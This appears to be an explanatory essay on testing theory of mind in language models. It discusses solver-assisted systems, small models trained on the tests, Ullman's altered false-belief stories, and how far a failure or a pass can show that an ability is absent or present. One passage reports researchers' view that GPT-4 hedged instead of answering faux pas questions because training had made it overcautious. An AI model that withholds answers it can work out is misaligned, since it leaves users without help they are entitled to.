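The system records facts using predicates. Some describe the physical world, such as where a person is, what a container holds, whether it is open and what someone is holding. Others describe what each person has seen, said and heard. There are seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. (The published rule file has "hear" instead of "ask".) Someone can open a fridge, for example, only if they are where the fridge is. Afterwards, the fridge is open and the person has seen everything in it. When someone tells the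 others something, everyone present has heard it.

The system answers a question in four steps, three of which call on a language model:

1. The model reads the description of the setting and writes down the starting state.
2. The model reads the story and turns it into a list of actions.
3. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, goes through the list. If an action's preconditions are true, it applies the effects, and otherwise it ignores the action.
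4. The model receives the resulting record, including what each person has seen and heard at each point, and reasons in writing before it answers.

Yi and colleagues tried this on two sets of questions about what people believe and want. The MMToM-QA questions are about one person moving around an apartment, and the MuMa-ToM questions are about several people who act and talk. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and for two reduced versions of the system, along with published human scores.

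| | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, reasoning in writing | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o writes the rules as well | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| List of actions, but no program to work out their effects | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| Full PDDL-MIND | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 |

The full system did better than people on one test and came fairly close on the other. It did less well on FanToM, which consists of conversations that people join and leave, scoring 80 per cent compared with 87.5 for people. The scores of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, also rose, from 69.4 to 90.9 per cent on MMToM-QA and from 58.6 to 88.6 on MuMa-ToM.

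In the reduced versions, the list of actions alone accounted for 16 of the 26.9 points GPT-4o gained on MMToM-QA and 37.8 of the 47 it gained on MuMa-ToM. Working out the effects of the actions added about ten more points on each. GPT-4o scored slightly lower when it had to write its own rules about who sees what than when it had Yi and colleagues' rules but no program to work out the effects, so it was better at using such rules than at producing them.

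Yi and colleagues then inspected 40 of the full system's mistakes, 20 from each test. In 13, the record was wrong or incomplete. In one, David opens and closes the fourth kitchen cabinet and is about to open the third. The model had listed the fourth cabinet as a place instead of a container, so the program rejected the actions that followed, and the record did not show that David had seen any cabinets.

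In the other 27 cases, the record was correct but the model's conclusion from it was wrong. In one example, Karen opens and closes the fridge, then opens and closes a microwave with a bag of chips in it. The question is whether she has been trying to get the chips or a remote control. She saw the chips and left them there, so the remote control is more likely. GPT-4o's response included both the fact that she had not taken the chips and the possibility that she was looking for something else, but its answer was still the chips.

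### What the harder tests measure

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on such tests mainly because their parsing and state tracking are unreliable, not because they reason badly about beliefs. They estimate that if two-thirds of the full system's errors are reasoning errors, such errors affect only about 8 per cent of questions. With a sample of 40, the true figure could easily be between 6 and 9 per cent, which would not change the argument much.

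But the argument doesn't hold, because a question can need reasoning even if the model rarely gets that reasoning wrong. Suppose we give students calculators for an exam of word problems, and their marks rise from 61 to 88 per cent. This shows that many of their mistakes were in arithmetic, but the exam still tests whether they can set up an equation, because they had to do that for every problem they got right. Similarly, in PDDL-MIND, GPT-4o still has to work out the answer from the record, and it usually succeeds. To find out how many questions need no further reasoning, we would have to remove the last call to the model and let the solver answer by itself. Our four-rule program can do this for Sally, but for Karen someone would have to add a rule about what it means to leave something behind.

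"State tracking" also doesn't fully describe the solver's work. Besides recording facts about the world, such as that the chips are in the microwave, the solver records that Karen has seen them, using a rule that connects what people do with what they know. Theory of mind includes attributing knowledge to others, and the experiments in which chimpanzees competed for food were designed to test whether they could do this. PDDL-MIND gives GPT-4o a complete list of what each person has seen and heard. We could call compiling this list bookkeeping that comes before the real test of theory of mind, but it seems just as reasonable to say that the solver has done part of the theory of mind.

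Another version of the experiment would help to decide between these descriptions. It would give the model a correct record of where everyone and everything is at each moment, but leave out what people have seen and heard. If scores rose nearly as much as before, the model's difficulty would be in keeping track of the world; otherwise, it would be in working out what people know. Neither of the reduced versions in the table distinguishes between these two difficulties.

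On MMToM-QA, the solver helped GPT-4o mainly with questions about goals, like the one about Karen. Its score on these rose from 43.5 per cent to 85.7, while its score on questions about beliefs rose only from 85.3 to 91. Guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent, so without the solver the model seems to have been making a systematic mistake about goals, perhaps by assuming that people want whatever they come across. It made far fewer such mistakes once it had a list of what each person had seen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had little difficulty with the belief questions, which are the closest to the classic false-belief tasks. It scored 93.3 per cent on them without the solver and 92.7 with it.

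Yi and colleagues' practical advice still holds despite these objections. They suggest that test designers run their tests with and without a solver and look at the questions that models still get wrong when the record is correct. Those questions may well require difficult reasoning about minds. Yi and colleagues also admit that their gains may partly reflect how well their rules fit these particular tests. The rules suit stories in which verbs such as "move" and "open" always have the same consequences. They would be less useful for a story about someone who is hiding, where what happens next may depend on how much that person minds being found.

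### Small models that learn the tests

If a short program can pass these tests, perhaps a small language model can learn to pass them without anything like human reasoning. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several small models from the open-weight Qwen 2.5 family on 3,200 questions. The training questions went up to the third order (three levels of belief), and one of the tests used fourth-order questions.

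The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, at first got 23.8 per cent of the fourth-order questions right. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the required format, it got 85.8 per cent right. GPT-4o, which is far larger but had no such training, got 46.2 per cent. During training, the smaller models almost stopped writing out their reasoning, which Lu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". The responses of one model with 1.5 billion parameters became 88 per cent shorter, while its score on Hi-ToM, a set of stories with questions of every order up to the fourth, rose from 40.7 to 79.2 per cent. Models trained only to reproduce the correct answers, without any reasoning, did about as well.

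Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve such tests without explicitly simulating anyone's mental states, and our program supports this conclusion. One of the Hi-ToM questions asks where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. The story has more than thirty sentences, and most people would need notes to follow it. But the correct answer is just where the tangerine was when the four characters were last together with it, which is the blue pantry. The program can answer such questions at any order if we give it a record for every group of characters as well as for every pair, and five characters form only 31 groups. This should not surprise us, because a script generated the stories and the answers.

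It is less clear what the small models learned. They might keep track of the characters internally, as our program does, without writing anything down. They might instead have picked up regularities in the script. Lu and colleagues found that in ExploreToM, another of their sources, the correct answer is "yes" to 22 per cent of questions and "no" to only 4 per cent, and they left these yes-or-no questions out of the training.

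ToMi's stories come from a different script, and its questions stop at the second order. After reinforcement learning, the smallest model got only 54.3 per cent of these easier questions right, so much of what it had learned was probably specific to the stories it trained on. The version that had learned only from correct answers scored 77.8 per cent, but for models trained that way, scores on a set of school mathematics problems fell almost to zero.

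One of the largest models did write out who had seen what. Lu and colleagues removed the conclusions from its reasoning on the fourth-order questions and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, whose score rose from 30.5 to 77.3 per cent. The model that produced this reasoning, which had seven billion parameters, had gained about as much from training as the others, so we could not have told from the scores alone which models reasoned in a way that another system could use.

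### Whose ability is it?

When GPT-4o and a solver together score 88.3 per cent, it is unclear which of them, if either, has the ability being tested. In Block's view, a performance is misleading about a system's intelligence to the degree that it merely echoes someone else's. One of his examples is a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies if there is a sensible person at the other end, but we do not credit the radio with intelligence. In another, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

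GPT-4o translates the story into actions and interprets the solver's record at the end, and how well it does this affects the result. With the same rules and program, the language model Kimi-K2 scored 74.5 per cent on MMToM-QA and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.9 per cent. But Yi and colleagues supplied the principle that people know about what happens in front of them, and the solver applied it. We can say that the combined system keeps track of what people know, but it would be misleading to say this of GPT-4o based on the same score.

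The model deserves more of the credit if it writes the solver. A reader who works out who the murderer is by drawing up a table of who was in the library at midnight has still solved the mystery, even though they used the table to keep track of some of the facts. With PDDL-MIND, GPT-4o scored 74.9 per cent when it wrote the rules itself and 88.3 per cent when it used rules from Yi and colleagues, so it deserves more of the credit for the lower score.

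In some systems between these cases, the model writes a program in a language that already contains much psychology. Chandra and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4, an open-weight model from 2026, the manual for one such language, memo, along with a problem. In the problem, Travis, who lives in San Diego, looks up which University of California campus his friend Rachel attends and then buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she studies at Irvine.

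DeepSeek v4 listed nine campuses and estimated how attractive it would be to reach each one by car, train or plane. For Irvine, which is a short drive away, it gave these options scores of 4, 2 and −2, and for Berkeley 1, 0 and 5. It then wrote a memo program in which Travis knows the campus and tends to choose the option with the highest score. Memo converts the scores into probabilities:

P(plane | Irvine) = e⁻² / (e⁴ + e² + e⁻²) ≈ 0.002

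P(plane | Berkeley) = e⁵ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁵) ≈ 0.98

These figures assume that the constant for how reliably Travis picks the best option is 1. If all nine campuses are equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule then gives Irvine a probability below 0.1 per cent.

Chandra and colleagues stress that memo, not the language model, carried out this inference. Memo's designers had also built in the assumption that people tend to choose what suits them. DeepSeek v4 supplied the geography and treated Travis's choice of transport as evidence of what he knew. When asked whether Boston is a faster drive from Dartmouth or from Yale, it wrote ordinary code without memo.

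That decision is part of noticing that a situation calls for reasoning about minds at all, which Wagner and colleagues said question-and-answer tests leave out. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes a similar system, in which a language model sets up a model of the person for a separate program to run. If the person can see everything relevant, the system can leave their beliefs out of the model, because those beliefs will match the facts.

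We could test how much a language model understands of what its solver does by giving it a faulty solver. Suppose the solver has a rule that everybody in the story sees everything, so its record shows Sally watching Anne move the marble to the box, even though Sally was out of the house. A model that relies on the solver for its theory of mind will answer "box", but one that can work out for itself what Sally knows should notice that the record is wrong, provided it still has the story.

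## What a failure shows

In early 2023, soon after Kosinski first reported that GPT-3.5 could pass false-belief tasks, Ullman took one story of each type and altered it in four small ways, each of which should change the answer. In one of the original stories, Sam cannot see into a bag of popcorn and reads its label, which says "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99 per cent probability of completing a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. It gave almost the same answer when the bag was transparent and Sam could see the popcorn.

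| Alteration | Answer GPT-3.5 preferred | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend, whom Sam believes, has said that the bag holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
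| John put the cat in a glass chest, and Mark moved it to a clear plastic box | John thinks the cat is in the chest | 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket and then on the box, and John looks around the room | John thinks the cat is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark has phoned John to say that he will move the cat to the box | John thinks the cat is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat to the box | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

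All eight answers are wrong. If Sam cannot read, it isn't clear what Sam would believe, but the label gives Sam no reason to expect chocolate. Ullman concluded that models like GPT-3.5 had probably not learned anything like theory of mind.

Ullman argues that a few odd failures can count for a lot, even against many successes. He gives the example of a machine that gets a hundred easy multiplications right, such as 5 × 5, but fails completely on 213 × 261. Giving this machine 99 per cent for multiplication would be misleading, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers and never learned a method.

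However, most people would also fail to work out in their heads that 213 × 261 is 55,593. Someone who says 55,493 probably knows how to multiply and made a slip, while someone who says 25 probably doesn't. We can learn more from the kind of mistake than from the fact that there was one. GPT-3.5 always gave the answer to the original story. Poor understanding of transparent plastic can't explain this, because the plastic has nothing to do with Mark's phone call or Sam's friend. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 had learned how such stories usually end.

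But the alterations did have some effect. Ullman also had GPT-3.5 complete a sentence about what Sam, who is delighted to have found the bag, loves eating. With the transparent bag, the model preferred "popcorn" to "chocolate" by 58 per cent to 36. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported "chocolate" because the story contained an accidental double space, which made the model prefer "chocolate" by 53 per cent to 39. The extra space has nothing to do with what Sam likes, and it could change the answer only because the two probabilities were already fairly close. We would not know this if the answer had only been marked right or wrong.

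### What else a model could be missing

To answer correctly about the transparent bag, a model needs more than the ability to attribute beliefs. It also has to know or work out that:

- people can see through transparent plastic;
- someone who reads the label on a bag is looking at the bag;
- someone who looks at popcorn will usually recognise it;
- people trust their own eyes more than a label;
- a story can mention a label that makes no difference.

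Some of these are auxiliary demands, like the demands on memory and self-control that make the Sally-Anne task hard for toddlers. They weaken the evidence from a failure more than the evidence from a pass. In an earlier illustration, a model passed new stories with probability 0.8 if it had theory of mind and 0.3 if it did not. A failure then lowers the probability that the model has theory of mind from 50 to 22 per cent. Now suppose that the stories also require an understanding of transparency, and that half of all models lack this, whether or not they have theory of mind. The chances of passing fall to 0.4 and 0.15. A pass is still 2.67 times as likely with theory of mind as without it, but a failure now lowers the probability of theory of mind only from 50 to 41 per cent.

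*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and colleagues, 2024) investigates which step models were missing. The researchers used 14 stories with transparent containers. In one, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers added or reworded one step at a time and gave each version of each story to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twenty times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

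| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22 | 20 |
| The container is "see-through" | 19 | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19 | 20 |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |
| She recognises what the label says instead | not tested | 27 |
| She visualises what is inside instead | not tested | 56 |

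Explaining that people could see into the container made no difference, so the models' main problem was probably not the word "transparent". Saying that Anna looked at the container helped, but GPT-4 did well only when the story said that she recognised what was inside. The last two versions tested whether adding as many words (Anna recognises the label) or referring to her mind (she visualises the contents) would help as much. Neither helped nearly as much. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models often failed to infer that someone who sees a clear container knows what is in it.

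GPT-4 sometimes connected seeing with knowing. In one of Kosinski's controls, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Pi and colleagues also used, solved 90 per cent of the contents tasks with the controls included. It could apparently make the connection when someone looked into a bag, but usually did not when someone read the label on a clear container. The tasks' wording also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

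### People get some of them wrong too

Ullman expected that the alterations would not matter to anyone with theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues checked this by giving similarly altered stories to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models did badly too, and Hu and colleagues point out that models did significantly worse than people.

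People have little trouble with ordinary stories. In *CogBattery* (2026), a set of tests for comparing models with people, people answered more than 98 per cent of both the false-belief and the true-belief stories correctly, while models averaged 77 per cent on the false-belief stories and 89 per cent on the true-belief ones. So something about the alterations makes the altered stories hard for people. Strachan and colleagues suggest that people and models may both stick to a familiar script, or both overlook physical facts such as transparency. If adults who have theory of mind can fail these stories, a failure does not prove that a model lacks it. People and models still differ in degree, and that difference needs explaining.

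Strachan and colleagues attributed another of GPT-4's failures to caution. In one of their faux pas stories, Jill has just bought curtains for her new house, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer is no, but GPT-4 often replied that the story did not make this clear. The GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses to questions of this kind.

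GPT-4 might have been unable to work out what Lisa knew or to choose between several possibilities, or it might have worked out the answer but avoided committing to it. To find out, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 answered correctly for every story. Its answers also changed, as people's did, when a story suggested that the speaker knew, so it was not simply repeating "didn't know", as LLaMA2 may have been.

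The researchers think that training meant to stop GPT-4 from making unsupported claims had made it too cautious for this test. Its original answer was defensible, since the story never says what Lisa knew, and it counted as a failure only because people are willing to guess.

### Three ways to hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers often interpret models' failures unfairly. Psychologists who study people allow for both misleading passes and misleading failures, but researchers who test models usually worry only about misleading passes. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of factor that can make a competent model fail.

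A model may fail a test because the task also requires a skill that the test isn't meant to measure. Researchers found that language models could match people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Others then tried an alphabet with the letters in a scrambled order, and the models did worse, which seemed to show that they could not reason by analogy. The original researchers replied that the new puzzles required the models to count positions in the alphabet, which they did badly unless they could run a program to count. A model might therefore understand the analogy and still get the letter wrong.

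A model may also fail because it has too little computation to reach the answer. Huginn, an experimental model, can process its internal state a variable number of times before it produces a word. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars, with a blank for what was too big. Huginn ranked "jars" above "glow sticks" after a few rounds of processing, but ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher after more rounds.

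The third factor is interference, where one process in the model disrupts another. Researchers trained a small network on a kind of addition that works like a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The network memorised the examples it had seen and developed a general method that would work for any sum. But it kept making mistakes on new sums until later in training, when it lost the memorised answers that had been interfering with that method.

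For Millière and Rathkopf, a demand is auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Counting letters is independent of reasoning by analogy, and knowing what "transparent" means is independent of attributing beliefs. The step that GPT-4 missed in the ice cream story is harder to classify. Researchers who hid food from dominant chimpanzees were testing whether subordinates understood what others could see and therefore knew. If that understanding is part of theory of mind, then telling GPT-4 that Anna recognises the ice cream supplies an inference that the model should have to make itself. GPT-4 still had to infer what Anna liked from her knowledge and her delight. It seems to have been able to do this, but often failed to infer what someone knows from what they can see.

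### More time to think

If models fail partly because they have too little computation, they should do better when they can reason in writing before they answer. De Haan and colleagues tested this by giving their new versions of Ullman's stories to four reasoning models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and Anthropic's Claude) and to Claude with its reasoning turned off. Their published scores cover seven of the eight alterations, with two questions on each. A response got full marks if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and half marks if it came close or if the model later corrected itself.

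| Model | Five alterations (out of 10) | Transparent containers (out of 2) | "On" instead of "in" (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude, not reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |

Ten questions are too few to measure the benefit of reasoning precisely, but one of Claude's mistakes suggests how it might help. Jake fills a shoe box with toys, writes a label for it, and then reads the label as "nike shoes". With its reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label "would override his memory". When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer to toys and explained that Jake had just put them there. The question may have been a hint that the first answer was wrong, but it contained no new information about Jake, so Claude must already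 have been able to find the right answer.

The models did far worse on stories with transparent containers and stories where the object was on something instead of in it. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. There may be a simpler explanation for the second type. In their story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The model has to say where Adu will look for the flower when he comes back into the room. The official answer is the suitcase, because he can see the flower there. But the story doesn't say that Adu looks around the room, as Ullman's story says John does, so he might well head for the chest before noticing that the flower is on the suitcase.

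In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, without considering whether he could see the flower. This could be the same reliance on a familiar script that GPT-3.5 seemed to show, or it could be a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question. The researchers could have asked whether Adu sees the flower when he comes in, and given the new stories to people as well. GPT-5 also lost marks on a question that has no definite answer, about which way a driver who cannot read a road sign will turn.

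More reasoning does not always help. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results for o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, on a reworded version of the ToMi stories. When o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its score on false-belief stories rose from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent, but its score on true-belief stories fell from 65.5 to 28.5, leaving its average at 64. The model had mostly become more likely to say that a character was mistaken, but someone who had used only the false-belief stories would have concluded that more reasoning had revealed a hidden ability. More effort did not have this effect on o1, a larger model, whose true-belief score rose from 37 to 49 per cent.

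### The way of asking

A model can also fail because it has trouble with the form of the question. Hu and Levy (2023) studied this with grammar in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They compared the probabilities that six models gave to sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also asked the models which sentence was better English. Comparing the probabilities generally gave results at least as good as asking. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure when asked is not conclusive evidence that it hasn't learned the grammar.

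*CogBattery* similarly found that the probabilities models gave to their answers contained information that their written statements of confidence did not. On a scale of how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the probabilities from 41 models scored 0.76 and the written statements scored 0.57.

For false-belief stories, it may matter less whether a model answers a question or completes a sentence. Trott and colleagues found that rephrasing their stories as questions made the models only slightly more accurate. But a single verb can make a large difference. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 17 open models. Some passages end with a sentence about where a character "thinks" the object is, and others with one about where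 the character "goes to get" it. The table shows how often a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was correct once its main training had ended. The researchers had checked that the passages were not in its training data.

| Final sentence | Character did not see the move | Character saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | 94% | 19% |
| "goes to get" | 54% | 90% |

Despite the 19 per cent, OLMo 2's answers did depend on what the character had seen. With "thinks", it named the old location 94 per cent of the time when the character had missed the move and 81 per cent when the character had seen it, a difference of 13 percentage points. With "goes to get", the figures were 54 and 10 per cent, a difference of 44 points. The model was therefore much more sensitive to what the character had seen than its results with "thinks" suggest.

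Kouwenhoven and colleagues think that models learn to associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs, and that this association can interfere with reasoning about what the character knows. They tested this on a smaller OLMo 2 model by measuring how "thinks" changed its internal activity and then subtracting that change. The model became more accurate about characters who had seen the move. This looks like a case of the interference that Millière and Rathkopf describe. It may also help explain why GPT-3.5 gave a 99 per cent probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, but only a 54 per cent probability that he would look for it there.

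Training models to reason made the effect of "thinks" stronger, which seems to conflict with de Haan and colleagues' results. But the two studies tested these models under very different conditions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored the probabilities of the final word, so the reasoning models could not write anything before answering.

People also often get help that models do not. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. In a study by Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon, toddlers likewise needed useful practice questions before they could pass a false-belief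 task. It would be inconsistent to count their success as evidence of ability but refuse to give a model any practice.

### Katzir's objection

The linguist Roni Katzir argues that a language model's failures show a lack of competence. This was one of Katzir's objections, in 2023, to a claim that language models explain human language better than linguists' theories do. People often struggle with a complicated sentence even though they know the grammar, because they can process only so much at once. As *Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the objection, language models have no such distinction between competence and performance.

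People get tired, lose interest and forget how a sentence began, and psychologists know a good deal about how this affects their answers. A model does not get tired, and GPT-3.5 used the same number of steps for each token however hard the question was. When we explain away its mistakes, we may be assuming without evidence that it has human weaknesses.

But if Katzir is right, changing the conditions of a test should not turn failures into successes, unless the change gives the model information it needs to answer. Several results above seem to contradict this. Huginn corrected its answer about the glow sticks after more rounds of processing, with no change to its parameters or to the sentence. GPT-4 could say that Lisa probably did not know about the curtains when the researchers asked what was more likely. Hu and Levy also note that Katzir's own evidence came from asking ChatGPT to compare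 two sentences, a kind of method they found could underestimate what a model has learned.

Katzir's defenders could reply that some of these changes supply the ability instead of revealing it. This is a fair criticism of the story in which Anna recognises what is inside the container. It may also apply to examples in a prompt, since a model can learn a new task from them. But it doesn't apply to extra processing, which adds no information about the question. A model that processes a sentence for longer can be considered the same system, just as a student who uses a pencil to work through a problem is the same student.

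They could also argue that an ability this unreliable is not the one people have. If a double space or a choice of verb can change a model's answer about a character, the model may have only part of what we mean by theory of mind. This seems to be the best version of the objection, and it is compatible with the experiments. It also matters in practice, because someone who relies on a model to understand people needs it to do so without a carefully chosen prompt. However, people's answers also depend on wording and on how much help they get, so we have to compare the reliability of models and people on the same stories.

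GPT-3.5's eight failures are good evidence that it relied on the usual endings of such stories when Ullman tested it. They are weaker evidence that it could not have done better under other conditions, since there is always another prompt to try. Pi and colleagues could not run their last two checks on the version of GPT-3.5 they had been using, because OpenAI had already retired it.

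## Why absence is harder to prove than presence, and when it is not

In 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen noticed that many of the model's reported failures disappeared when someone wrote a better prompt. Gwern wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model write an answer, and a wrong answer may only mean that the prompt was poor.

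Ullman's example of a multiplying machine supports the opposite conclusion, because a single failure, on 213 × 261, outweighs a hundred easy successes. Gwern and Ullman can both be right, because they are addressing different claims.

### Two claims and two asymmetries

Let C be the set of suitable conditions for a test: all the prompts, examples, tools and amounts of thinking time that do not give the answer away. Let R(c) mean that the model reliably does X in conditions c, where X might be predicting what someone with a false belief will do. We can then make two claims about the model:

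capability: R(c) holds for at least one c in C

robustness: R(c) holds for every c in C

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do X under some suitable conditions | One set of conditions in which it reliably does X | Failure in every suitable set of conditions |
| Robustness: the model does X whenever conditions are suitable | Success in every suitable set of conditions, which nobody can finish testing | One fair failure |

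Much of the argument about language models is between people who are thinking of different rows of this table. When Millière and Rathkopf warn against reading too much into failures, they are defending claims of capability. Ullman used his altered stories mainly to attack claims of robustness. Someone could find a prompt with which GPT-3.5 gets the transparent bag right without showing that it is robust, or find one more story that it gets wrong without showing that it is incapable.

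One correct answer doesn't show that a model can do a task reliably, because it may be luck. In 2020, one user asked GPT-3 how many cookies there are on four plates with two cookies on each. It took about twenty attempts to get the answer 8, and even then GPT-3 wrote that there were 4 cookies, "so the answer is 8". A program picking numbers from one to ten at random would have an 88 per cent chance of producing an 8 at least once in twenty attempts. Another user wrote the question as a textbook exercise, and GPT-3 answered that there were four plates and so eight cookies. This is better evidence, but we would want to see the result repeated.

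*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, handles this with two thresholds. A model is capable of a task if its probability of success is at least δ, which is set high enough to exclude lucky guesses. The task is effectively impossible for the model if that probability is below ε, which is very close to zero. GPT-3's one success in twenty probably falls between the two, where there is no simple answer to whether the model can do the task.

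"Fair" also needs a careful definition. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because the cause might be random variation in the model's output, an ambiguous question or a mistake in reading the answer. The remedy is to look for failures that recur across similar items. A failure is therefore fair when the model repeatedly gets the same kind of question wrong and X is the only obstacle.

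### Luck, and obstacles that every question shares

A short test is enough to rule out guessing. Suppose a model correctly answers all 20 questions on a test where each has two possible answers. If it were guessing independently each time, the probability of this would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A guesser would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time.

Suppose a model has to write its own answers and gets none of n questions right. If its true success rate on such questions is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent once p is more than about 3/n, so we can be fairly confident that the success rate is no higher than that. After 20 failures the limit is about 15 per cent, and after 300 it is 1 per cent. The limit never reaches zero, and it applies only to the kind of prompt we used.

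Even a 1 per cent success rate may matter, because someone who can recognise a right answer could let the model try 300 times and have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one.

A model that gets every two-way question wrong is no more likely to be guessing than one that gets them all right. It must have some consistent bias, like the three-year-olds who point to where the marble really is.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but they seldom are. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that something about the format, such as having to answer with a single letter, would make even a model with theory of mind fail every question. Suppose also that a model without theory of mind would certainly fail them all. If the model fails all 20 questions, the probability that it has theory of mind falls from 50 per cent to 0.3/(0.3 + 1), or about 23 per cent, and it would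 still be about 23 per cent after 2,000 failures.

Shortcuts limit what we can learn from passes in the same way. If a model without theory of mind has a 30 per cent chance of having a shortcut that works on every question, a perfect score raises the probability of theory of mind from 50 per cent to at most 77 per cent.

### When a failure tells us more than a pass

Bayes's rule applies equally to evidence of presence and evidence of absence. A failure is strong evidence against an ability if systems that have the ability rarely fail, and weak evidence if they often do. The table shows the probability that a model that failed a test has theory of mind, assuming a model without it would fail with probability 0.9. The numbers are again only illustrative.

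| P(fail), with ability | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (a test with many other demands) | 5% | 31% | 80% |
| 0.05 (a test with few) | 0.6% | 5% | 33% |

On the test with few other demands, a single failure takes us from even odds to near certainty that the model lacks the ability. Absence is not hard to prove in this case, as long as we have good reason to believe that a model with the ability would fail with a probability of only 0.05. We often have good reason to believe something similar about people. If a healthy, willing adult who claims to speak fluent French cannot order a coffee in French, we can reject the claim without further tests.

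A failure can also be better evidence than a pass on the same test, because passing means little when almost any model can do it. In the earlier illustration of a model taking the classic Sally-Anne test, a pass raised the probability of theory of mind only from 50 to 53 per cent. A failure has a probability of 0.1 with the ability and 0.2 without it, so it lowers the probability of theory of mind from 50 to 33 per cent.

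Sometimes we can prove absence without testing. The four-rule program has no rule for telling, so we can see from its code that no telephone call will ever make it update Sally's record. For language models, Millière and Rathkopf cite a mathematical result about transformers, the design that most such models use. A transformer that has to answer in a single pass cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of steps. The result covers every prompt that poses such a problem, so we don't have to test them one by one. However, it doesn't apply to a model that can write out intermediate steps, since each step gives it another pass.

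### The argument from robustness

Ullman does not only deny that GPT-3.5 was robust. Ullman also takes its failures on the altered stories as a sign that it had not been using theory of mind on the original ones, which is a conclusion about capability. Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street set out the general form of this argument in *Deflating Deflationism*:

1. If a model has a cognitive ability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that ability suffices.
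2. The model fails a task of this type.
3. Therefore, we should be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes on other tasks.

They compare this to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor would start to wonder whether the student had cheated or had memorised questions the tutor kept reusing.

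The argument depends on what "suffices" means. If an ability is all that a task requires, it is almost true by definition that a model with the ability should perform robustly. But it is hard to find a task like that. Answering a question about Sam's popcorn takes more than attributing beliefs, because it also requires reading the story and knowing what people can see through. If we use "suffices" more loosely, so that a task may have other requirements too, a model can have the ability and still fail. The argument is then only as strong as our evidence that the model met those other requirements.

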